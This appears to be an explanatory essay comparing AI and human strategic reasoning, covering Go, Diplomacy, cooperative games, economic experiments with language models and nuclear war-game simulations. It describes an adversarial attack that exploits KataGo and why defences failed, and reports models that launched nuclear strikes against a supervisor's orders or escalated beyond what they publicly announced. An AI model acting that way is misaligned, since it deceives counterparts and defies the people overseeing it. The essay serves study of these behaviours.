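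Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters. They searched its network for concepts that contained information missing from human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Each grandmaster attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

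| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was just one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers had also selected concepts for being teachable, so the result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not whether they can learn all of them.

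AlphaZero's ideas were odd but intelligible. In one line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then continues developing pieces. In another, White pushes a pawn that was sheltering the king, a plan one grandmaster called "not natural". Attempts to convey one concept failed. It involved playing for space while a pawn behind, in positions where people tend to put other things first, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues suggest that people start with fixed ideas about which principles matter in a given position, and that AlphaZero does not. If both use mostly the same principles and only weight them differently, their reasoning differs in degree.

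### A trap that amateurs can see

The best evidence from Go for a difference in kind is a weakness in KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

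The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best human players, yet it lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the program's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

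Self-play can leave such a simple weakness in place because it guarantees unbeatable play only in an idealised version that explores everything. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and real programs learn mainly from those that their own games tend to reach. Ordinary self-play also trains a program on the assumption that its opponent will choose moves as it would. A person, by contrast, might wonder why an opponent was making seemingly pointless moves around a ring of stones.

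More computing power reduced the weakness without removing it. When KataGo had ten million steps of search per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

- Adding positions that contained the trap to KataGo's training stopped the original attacker. New attackers then beat the improved program, one of them with a different trick.
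- Training an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds produced a defender that beat most of the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker won 81% of its games against it at a moderate search setting, after using less than 5% as much computing power in training.
- Replacing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the failure, because a program that plays only its equal has little incentive to explore. By the capability test, the failure is stronger evidence of a difference in kind than move 37, since more search and targeted training did not fix it. But the newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training against attackers would make KataGo impractical to exploit. The failure also involves only one kind of shape on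 a board, which is narrow evidence for a claim about strategy in general.

### Seven players who need allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres. Only one can win outright, but players usually need allies to make progress. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they have to signal through their moves.

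Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without any human games. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they tested programs by putting one copy of a program at a table with six copies of another, where equal players would each score about 14.3%. One of these programs, SearchBot, had learned from human games.

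| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Each program does badly when the other players are all copies of a different program. This is true even of two versions of DORA trained by the same method from different random starts, so DORA's difficulty is not specific to opponents with human habits.

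Suppose two allied armies can capture a province only if one attacks and the other supports, and either army can take either role. One training run may settle on the northern army attacking, and another on the southern army attacking. If the northern player comes from the first run and the southern player from the second, both attack and the capture fails. More training only reinforces each player's own arrangement.

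In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy keeps its guarantee even if the opponent has learned a different equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that in games involving cooperation, self-play cannot guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power and memory.

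So this difference passes the capability test for a difference in kind, but people can differ from each other in the same way. A skilled British driver who keeps to the left in France is still likely to crash, and we wouldn't say she has a different kind of mind. She needs to know the local convention, and DORA had no way to learn human conventions.

DORA later played 50 games, each against six people. Its average score was 13%, and it came 32nd of the 43 players who played at least five games. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. One thought DORA failed to allow for vindictiveness. For example, when playing Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once and did not account for this turning them against it.

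Smith would make the same mistake if he stole the briefcase because he assumed that Jones cared only about money. DORA had to predict human anger, which doesn't require feeling anger, but it probably had little reason to learn how while playing against copies of itself.

### Cooks and card players

Similar failures occur in purely cooperative games, where rivalry cannot be the cause because the partners share a score. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks in a cramped kitchen deliver soup for points. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) found that self-play programs did very well with their own copies and much worse with people. For instance, a program that has always moved clockwise around the counter may keep blocking a person who goes the other way. Programs that had trained with a model of human play did better with people.

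In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Partners who share a code can pack extra meaning into a hint, and programs that train by playing with copies of themselves invent such codes. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) found that one such program scored about 24 points out of 25 with a copy of itself but only about 9 with people. Their training method, *other-play*, discourages arbitrary codes and raised the score with people to about 16.

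A program that scores well with people may still not be a good partner. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with an other-play program and with a simpler one that followed hand-written rules. Teams scored about the same with either program, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one.

### Keeping a program close to human play

One repair is to reward the program for winning and penalise it for straying from what people do. In the method that Bakhtin and colleagues built on in 2022, the program maximises

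expected payoff − λ × divergence from human play

The *divergence* is zero when the program chooses each action as often as people do, and grows as its choices move away from theirs. The number λ (lambda) sets how much this matters. The best solution gives each action a probability proportional to

human frequency × exp(payoff/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but A has a payoff of 1 and B has a payoff of 2. With λ = 1, A gets a weight of 0.9 × e¹, or about 2.45, and B gets 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, so the program chooses B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, the weights are about 49 for A and 298 for B, so it chooses B about 86% of the time. The program imitates people when λ is very large and chooses almost entirely by payoff when λ is close to zero.

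The program can still choose a rare move if its payoff is high enough. An action that people take once in 10,000 times, like move 37, becomes as likely as all other actions combined when its payoff exceeds theirs by about 9.2 × λ. But the program will never choose an action whose human frequency is zero, at any setting.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called Diplodocus this way. It models the other players as having a range of λ values and uses a low λ for itself, so it predicts that the others will follow human habits more closely than it does.

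Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Among those who played at least five games, the two versions came first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

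The experts who reviewed the games tended to find Diplodocus human-like but disagreed about its strength. One called the third-placed version exceptional, and another called it very weak.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined this kind of planning with a language model to negotiate in the full game. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice its human opponents' average, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later ran about two dozen more games. Cicero again usually outplayed people, but the team concluded that it was weak at persuasion and deception and won mainly through tactics.

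In these programs, a single number, λ, sets the balance between imitating people and maximising payoff. This is only partial evidence that the two differ in degree by the prediction test, because the formula takes the human frequencies as given, and they come from a large network trained on human games. Most of what makes the program play like a person is in that network, and λ only controls how much of it the program uses.

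Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program on human games and then switched to ordinary self-play, but it drifted away from human play as training went on.

### Partners the program has never met

Human data may not always be necessary. Researchers also train programs with many different artificial partners, in the hope that a new person will resemble one of them or at least seem less unfamiliar. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a program that infers its partner's strategy during the game and adapts to it. In a cooking game with 119 recruited participants, its teams scored higher than those using two earlier methods. The researchers limited the programs to human speed, so faster button-pressing can't explain the result.

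*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested a method that exposes a program to varied partners that play imperfectly. In Overcooked, the method improved coordination with 40 people and reduced collisions. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between programs, which the researchers attributed to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

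Varying the kitchens, as well as the partners, may help. Earlier work found that a single self-play program coordinated better with new people when it was trained across many environments. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both and report the best results among the methods they compared. A program that keeps facing new kitchens can't rely on a routine memorised for one of them, so it has to respond to what its partner is doing.

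These results suggest that some of the trouble with self-play comes from too little variety rather than from not having learned from people. But a small kitchen allows few ways to divide the work, so a varied set of artificial partners can cover most of what people do. By contrast, Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program inventing its own language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

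## Do language models reason like people in laboratory games?

A program trained by self-play has no data on how people play the ultimatum game, but a language model's training text probably includes many descriptions of it. Economists have spent decades measuring how people play small games like this one, so researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its choices with people's.

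When the rules change, recent models often adjust in the same direction as people, but they may adjust much more or much less. Models also differ so much from one another that a claim such as "language models cooperate" is seldom true of all of them.

### Guessing lower than people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the number-guessing game that economists had already run with people. Each model answered each version 50 times, in a fresh conversation each time. The instructions described the opponents, for example as undergraduates, and told the model it had the same skills and knowledge as them. The table below shows average guesses in two of the 18-player versions. The human averages come from Nagel (1995), and the last row shows the targets calculated from them.

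| | Half the average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Best answer against these people | 13.5 | 24.5 |

The researchers call the models more sophisticated than people because the models guessed closer to 0, the equilibrium, but a low guess doesn't necessarily win. Against Nagel's players, Claude would have done very well when the target was half the average, as would the two GPT models when it was two-thirds. Llama guessed closest to the equilibrium and would have done worst in both games.

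The models took account of who they were playing. In a two-player game, Gemini's average guess fell from 22.6 against first-year students to 5.5 against people at conferences on decision-making. Human guesses in the original experiment were also lower at the conferences, at 21.7 compared with 35.6 among the students.

In that two-player game the lower guess always wins, so naming 0 is a *weakly dominant strategy*, one that never does worse than any other, whatever the opponent does, though another may do just as well (against 50, for instance, both 0 and 20 win). None of the models' 500 answers to two-player games explained this. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), an article for the news site PsyPost, quotes the researchers' conclusion that AI reasoning "is not simply a more advanced version of human reasoning".

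The missed solution is poor evidence for that conclusion, because people miss it too. In the original experiment, by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel (2008), only 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0. The comparison is also uneven, because Grosskopf and Nagel counted people who chose 0, while Alekseenko and colleagues counted models that explained why 0 was safe. Llama's average guess against the conference audience was 0.88, so it must usually have chosen 0 or a number close to it.

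Depth of reasoning in this game also depends heavily on the size of the model. In the two-thirds game, a 2024 Llama model with 8 billion parameters guessed 42.5 on average, not far from the 50 that random answers would give, while one with 405 billion guessed 17.7. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (2024) placed the models it tested between level 0 and level 1, below human players. Models have therefore passed people on this measure as they have become more capable, as one would expect if the difference were one of degree.

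A model that reasons deeply in one game may not do so in another. In the money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A player who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20, one who expects the opponent to do this asks for 19, and so on down. Alekseenko and colleagues note that other researchers found models less sophisticated than people in this game. But people's depth of reasoning also varies from game to game.

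People seem to expect models to guess low. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment, with a £3 prize for the winner, in which participants chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. If people play differently against a model, even one that has learned perfectly how people play against each other will predict its own opponents badly.

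### Learning an opponent's habits

Repeated rock-paper-scissors can show whether a player learns, while the guessing game can't because it takes only one move. A player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. To win on average, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from 2025 with existing records of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 simple programs. The models played the same programs under matching instructions. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's own moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule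 programs, mostly because they found the patterns sooner. People reached similar win rates by the end. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse as the game went on.

To find out what separated the players, the researchers looked for short computer programs that would predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that works roughly like this:

1. A language model receives a program that predicts moves and suggests changes to it. The first program gives each move a one-in-three chance.
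2. The software adjusts the numbers in the new program to fit part of the records, then scores its predictions on the rest. Programs that are easier to read get a better score.
3. The best programs become the starting points for further changes.
4. At the end, the researchers take the simplest program that predicts almost as well as the best one.

They did this separately for people and for each model. The programs for people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 all had two main parts. One was a table of how well each move had done after each combination of the two players' last moves. The other was a record of the opponent's habits, which varied in size. The program for people used three numbers to record only how often the opponent played rock, paper and scissors. Gemini's used nine to record how often the opponent played each move after each previous move, and GPT-5.1's used 27.

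Suppose the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each move comes up a third of the time, so counting frequencies doesn't help a player predict the next one. A player who records which move follows which sees that paper comes after rock, and plays scissors. A player who counts only frequencies could still learn from the payoff table that scissors wins after rock. This would probably take longer because the table has 27 entries to fill, which fits the finding that people eventually caught up.

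The researchers also refitted each program's parameters to the other players. The program for people still predicted the models less accurately than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs still predicted people less accurately than the human program did. By the prediction test, this is some of the best evidence for a difference in kind, because changing the parameters did not eliminate these gaps in accuracy.

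But the main structural difference is the size of a table, and a person with a pencil could keep one with nine entries. The people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones, while the models apparently had a running record of the game in their input. Some of the difference may therefore come from the experimental setup. Wang and colleagues also point out that they modelled the average person, that experts might keep better records, and that a program can predict a player well without working the way the player does.

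The programs all predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, which is level-1 play. None reasoned about an opponent who was reasoning about them, as strategic reasoning in the full sense requires. Neither people nor models did much of this kind of reasoning here, and both had more trouble against opponents that looked for patterns in their moves.

An earlier experiment found that models adapted more slowly than people. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested late 2024 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models played 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors against two programs that people had faced in an earlier study. Both programs followed their rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss. Below, "moving up" means switching to the move that beats your last one (rock to paper), and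 "moving down" means switching to the move that your last one beats (rock to scissors). The figures are rounds won minus rounds lost.

| The program's rule | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stay after a win, move up after a loss | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Move down after a win, stay after a loss | +6.4 | −6.4 |

The models seem to have beaten one program and lost to the other largely because many of them usually moved down after a loss, regardless of opponent. Suppose a model loses with scissors against rock and then moves down to paper. The program in the top row usually stays with rock, so paper wins, but the other program usually moves down to scissors, so paper loses.

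The models' success against the first program is therefore no evidence that they had worked out its rule. People did adjust to the second program, which tends to repeat a losing move. The right response after a win is to repeat the winning move, and people did this over 20 percentage points more often against the second program than against the first.

The individual results varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 lost 20 more rounds than it won against the second program, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly broke even. But each model played each program only three times.

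The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that models improved between them. Wang and colleagues note that in even older experiments, GPT-3.5 played no better than chance, and GPT-4 could find simple patterns but still played worse than people. The studies also used different opponents and games of different lengths. Running the newer models against Zheng's two programs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

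### Learning to take turns

In a game economists call the battle of the sexes, two friends want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each friend gets 10 points for an evening together at their preferred event, 7 for an evening together at the other, and 0 for an evening apart. If they alternate between the two events, each averages 8.5 points.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play ten-round games of this type and others. GPT-4, released in 2023, kept choosing its own favourite when it faced a simple program that alternated between the two options. The players would then meet only every other evening, so with the points above, GPT-4 would average 5 points per evening and its partner 3.5.

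When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's moves, it learned to predict the alternation, but it didn't use this knowledge when choosing its own moves. It began to take turns when they had it predict the partner's next move before choosing, a method they called *social chain-of-thought* prompting.

In a further experiment, 195 people played with GPT-4, which was given this prompt in some games but not in others. When GPT-4 had the prompt, people coordinated with it better and more often thought they were playing with a person.

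Akata and colleagues also found GPT-4 unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even if the partner cooperated from then on. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. A sentence or two in the instructions changed both behaviours, so neither looks like a fixed limit on the model's reasoning, but they show that a model can have a correct belief about another player and fail to act on it.

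### From never cooperating to always

Zheng and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma that Pedro Dal Bó had run with students in 2005. In one version, the players knew only the chance that the game would continue after each round. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Chance of another round | None | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% |
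| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The models played against each other and the people played against people, so some of the differences may come from their opponents. The averages are also misleading. With a 75% chance of another round, the six models together cooperated 38% of the time, as people did, but only GPT-4o's individual rate was close to that figure.

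People also responded more sensibly than the models to the chance of another round. They cooperated more when that chance was 75% than when it was 50%, but the models as a group didn't. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected, and a player who defected while the other cooperated got 100. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, never cooperating again after a defection, cooperating throughout earns more than defecting at 75% but slightly less at 50%. At 50%, the game lasts two rounds on average, so cooperating earns 130 points and defecting earns 100 + 35 = 135. At 75%, it lasts four rounds on average, so cooperating earns 260 and defecting earns 205.

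DeepSeek-R1 and o1, both trained to reason at length before answering, always defected when the researchers told them there would be only one round. Defecting is a dominant strategy in that game, so these models could play such a strategy, at least in a game that is standard in textbooks.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also found large differences between models in the seven tournaments they ran. Most of the tournaments had 24 players, and each had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending.

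When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, most matches end after one round. Under that tournament's scoring, a player who cooperates against grim trigger earns 4 points on average, and one who defects earns about 5.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out by the third phase. Small advantages grew quickly because the rule for making copies squared each strategy's relative score.

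Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models' styles "strategic fingerprints". In a tournament with three language models, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) cooperated 63% of the time immediately after its partner exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Gemini was consistently the least forgiving, though it forgave more when a player who moved at random stayed in the tournament throughout.

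These tournaments included no people, so they can show differences among models but not between models and people. The developers' larger models may also have a different style from the small ones that played.

### Refusing imaginary money

Language models sometimes turn down low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, even though a player who cared only about money would accept them. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) had OpenAI models play responders with many different names, and found that the larger models' decisions followed the human pattern fairly closely. Zheng and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 turned down such offers.

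Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of two versions of ChatGPT with those of more than 100,000 people in a database covering several games, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. Where the models differed from people, they tended to be more generous. The models behaved roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's.

In the formula that adds some weight times the other player's points to one's own, this is a weight of 1. By the prediction test, a player with that weight differs from a more selfish person only in degree. But such a player would never refuse an offer, because refusing $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, and nobody gains. If a language model both cooperates generously and refuses low offers, the weight alone can't explain its behavior. Something else must be involved, such as a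 dislike of unfairness or a habit of writing what an offended person would write. It is hard to tell which, since the model loses nothing by refusing imaginary money.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Ordinary language models learn about human choices from text, but researchers can also train a model on the choices themselves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They called the resulting model Centaur.

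Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the original Llama did, and better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It still predicted well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, and in some types of experiment it had not been trained on. In one game where players had to predict an opponent's moves, Centaur predicted human opponents better than artificial ones, as people do.

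Centaur's critics doubt that it simulates how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, while most people can repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some of the experiments with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often kept predicting what people had chosen in the original task. A person who read the new instructions would have followed them, so Centaur was probably relying on patterns in the sequence of answers instead of understanding the task.

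Centaur can still be a good predictor despite these criticisms, but successful imitation shows little about the underlying process. The extra training made Centaur's predictions better than Llama's, which suggests that Llama hadn't learned from text alone to choose as people do.

### Recall, imitation or reasoning?

A language model may choose as people do for at least three reasons. It may be recalling a published result, such as that people refuse offers below about 20%. It may be imitating how people write about such situations, without recalling any experiment. Or it may be working out what to do from the rules and the other player's likely behaviour. These can also combine, as when a person half remembers a game and has to reason about the rest.

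One test is to change the payoffs of a famous game while keeping its rules, as Zheng and colleagues did with rock-paper-scissors. When rock beat scissors, the winner got 4 points and the loser 0. Any other win paid 3 points and gave the loser 1, and ties paid 2 each. In equilibrium, players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. The models still played each move about a third of the time, which suggests that they were relying on the familiar version, but people did the same. Against a player who chooses each move equally often, rock earns an average of 2.33 points a round and scissors only 1.67, so both groups could have scored more against such a player by choosing rock more often and scissors less.

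Researchers can also disguise the game. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the guessing game as a television contest in which each player puts between 0 and 100 stones in a pot. In the 18-player version with two-thirds of the average, Claude and GPT-4o hardly changed their answers, while GPT-4o mini's answer rose from 22 to 29 and Llama's fell to 0 every time. The range and the fraction stayed the same, so a model that knew the original could easily recognise it. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari (2024) used a stronger test, presenting each game as different situations, such as diplomacy or a meeting of friends. GPT-3.5 responded mostly to the situation, while GPT-4 also responded to the payoffs.

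Describing the same game in two ways can reveal imitation. A game with a die roll after each round is identical to a one-round game when the roll has no chance of leading to a second round. Dal Bó's students cooperated 9% of the time in the die-roll version and 10% in the one-round version, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% and 38% of the time. The most likely reason is that descriptions of games that might continue often appear with cooperation in the text the model learned from. A model working from the actual chances would have treated the die-roll version as a single round.

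Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't explain their results, because the matches ended at random and no published tournament had included these models. These conditions rule out copying a recorded game, but a model could still recall the standard textbook advice to cooperate when the game will probably last and defect when it won't.

They also argue that the models' written explanations influenced their moves. For example, when matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated 63% of the time when its explanation mentioned the ending and 82% when it didn't. But the same features of a situation could affect both the explanation and the move. A better test would be to change the explanation before the model chooses and see whether the move changes too.

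The best evidence that models aren't just recalling their training data comes from Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games. The models could not have memorised a 300-round game in advance, because each opponent's moves depended partly on chance and often on what the model played. Copying average human play can't explain the results either, since the strongest models found patterns sooner than people did. The models must have learned something from the rounds they had played.

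What the models learned isn't necessarily deep. Repeated rock-paper-scissors may be unusually easy for them, because noticing that paper tends to follow rock is much like predicting the next word in a sentence, the task that language models train on most. A harder test would be a new game in which the opponent's past moves contain no useful pattern and the player has to work out what the opponent wants.

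### Do models differ more from each other than from people?

In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 differed more from each other than either did from people. With a 75% chance of another round, their cooperation rates were 98 percentage points apart, and neither was more than 62 points from the human average. A researcher who had tested only one of them could have concluded that language models are far more cooperative than people or far less, depending on which one.

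In the guessing game, the differences among models are closer in size to the differences between models and people. The five models' averages in the two-thirds game covered 19 points, and each model was between 14 and 34 points away from Nagel's players. But all the models guessed lower than people. In Wang and colleagues' games, the program that described Gemini predicted GPT-5.1's moves almost as well as Gemini's, and the program that described GPT-5.1 did similarly well on Gemini, although the models come from rival companies. The program that described people was clearly worse at predicting any of the models.

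All these comparisons use the average of human play, which individuals may not match. A group of students who cooperate 38% of the time may include some who always cooperate and others who never do, so a model that always cooperates might play just like one of those students. But many copies of one model can vary much less than many people. If 1,000 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played the two-thirds game, about two-thirds of them would answer between 13 and 19, judging by the spread of its 50 answers, while 1,000 people would give answers across the whole range.

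## How do language models behave in simulated wars and nuclear crises?

In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or commanders and work through an imaginary conflict. Since 2024 researchers have run war games with language models, which often threaten each other with nuclear weapons and sometimes use them. How often they do either depends heavily on the model, the rules and the wording of the prompt. Few of these experiments include human players, so they are better evidence of how models behave than of how they differ from people.

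Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first of these simulations in 2024. In each run, copies of one model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, led eight invented nations that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that every model escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models had rare bursts of violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

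### A crisis game with thirty options

Payne released the most detailed study so far in February 2026. It had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. One player led State Alpha, which has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which has a much larger army.

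A turn goes like this:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, how far it can trust the opponent, and how well each side predicts the other.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It writes a public announcement of what it will do, then privately chooses what it will actually do.
4. The software reveals both actions at once. Territory moves towards the player who chose the more escalatory action, and a bigger gap between the two actions moves more of it.
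5. A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which pushes it one to three steps higher. Only the player who had the accident learns that it was one.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's. The bottom eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The next option is a return to starting positions, followed by 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures. The top ten are nuclear, and range from announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers the software used to rank them.

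A player who gains enough territory wins at once. Otherwise, whoever holds more at the end wins. Nine games had no deadline in the story and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

### Deadlines and accidents

The table shows how many games each model won against the other two.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
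| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In the four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalation, slowly lost ground, and never won. In the eight games with one, it always climbed at least as far as the ladder's first nuclear strike, and it won 75% of them. In one game, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on turn 19, just after Gemini had predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. The number of games is small, however, and the games with deadlines also had different stories. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

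No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes announcements and threats as well as the use of battlefield nuclear weapons. (Payne's article for King's College London attaches the 25% to battlefield use.) For actions at or above the first nuclear strike, the study gives 18% in one place and 14%, or 4 out of 28, in another. Nuclear threats don't seem to have helped much, but to know, we would also need the rate after conventional actions. If opponents de-escalated after only 10% of those, nuclear-level actions would have more than doubled the chance.

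Full nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less severe but still extreme options, a final warning and a campaign of battlefield strikes, and the accident rule turned both into full nuclear war. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the study for counting such accidents as the models' own behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the study's breakdown makes GPT-5.2 look more dangerous than Gemini, with full nuclear war in 14% of its games compared with 7% of Gemini's.

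There were 46 accidents, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the prompt suggested considering it. The models also treated each other's accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But against some opponents, assuming intent may not be an error. Suppose an opponent deliberately goes further than it announced on 60 turns out of 100, and accidents push it further on 4 of the other 40. Then 60 of its 64 surprises are deliberate, so assuming intent is usually right. Claude was this sort of opponent at higher levels of the ladder, where it went further than it announced about two-thirds of the time, though it kept its word 84% of the time at low levels.

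### What the prompts and rules asked for

The models wrote a good deal like Cold War leaders, partly because of their instructions. The profile of Beta's leader describes a man known for "unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing", which makes Gemini's claim that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait" less surprising. The profile also lists "personal legacy" among his main concerns. Claude's argument that retreat would damage its leader's legacy may therefore have come from the profile, which would make it weak evidence of pride.

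The leader profiles can't fully explain the models' behavior, because every model played both leaders and Payne reports that each kept its own style in both roles. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14%, and GPT-5.2 never. So the profile may have suggested unpredictability, but something in the models determined whether they used it.

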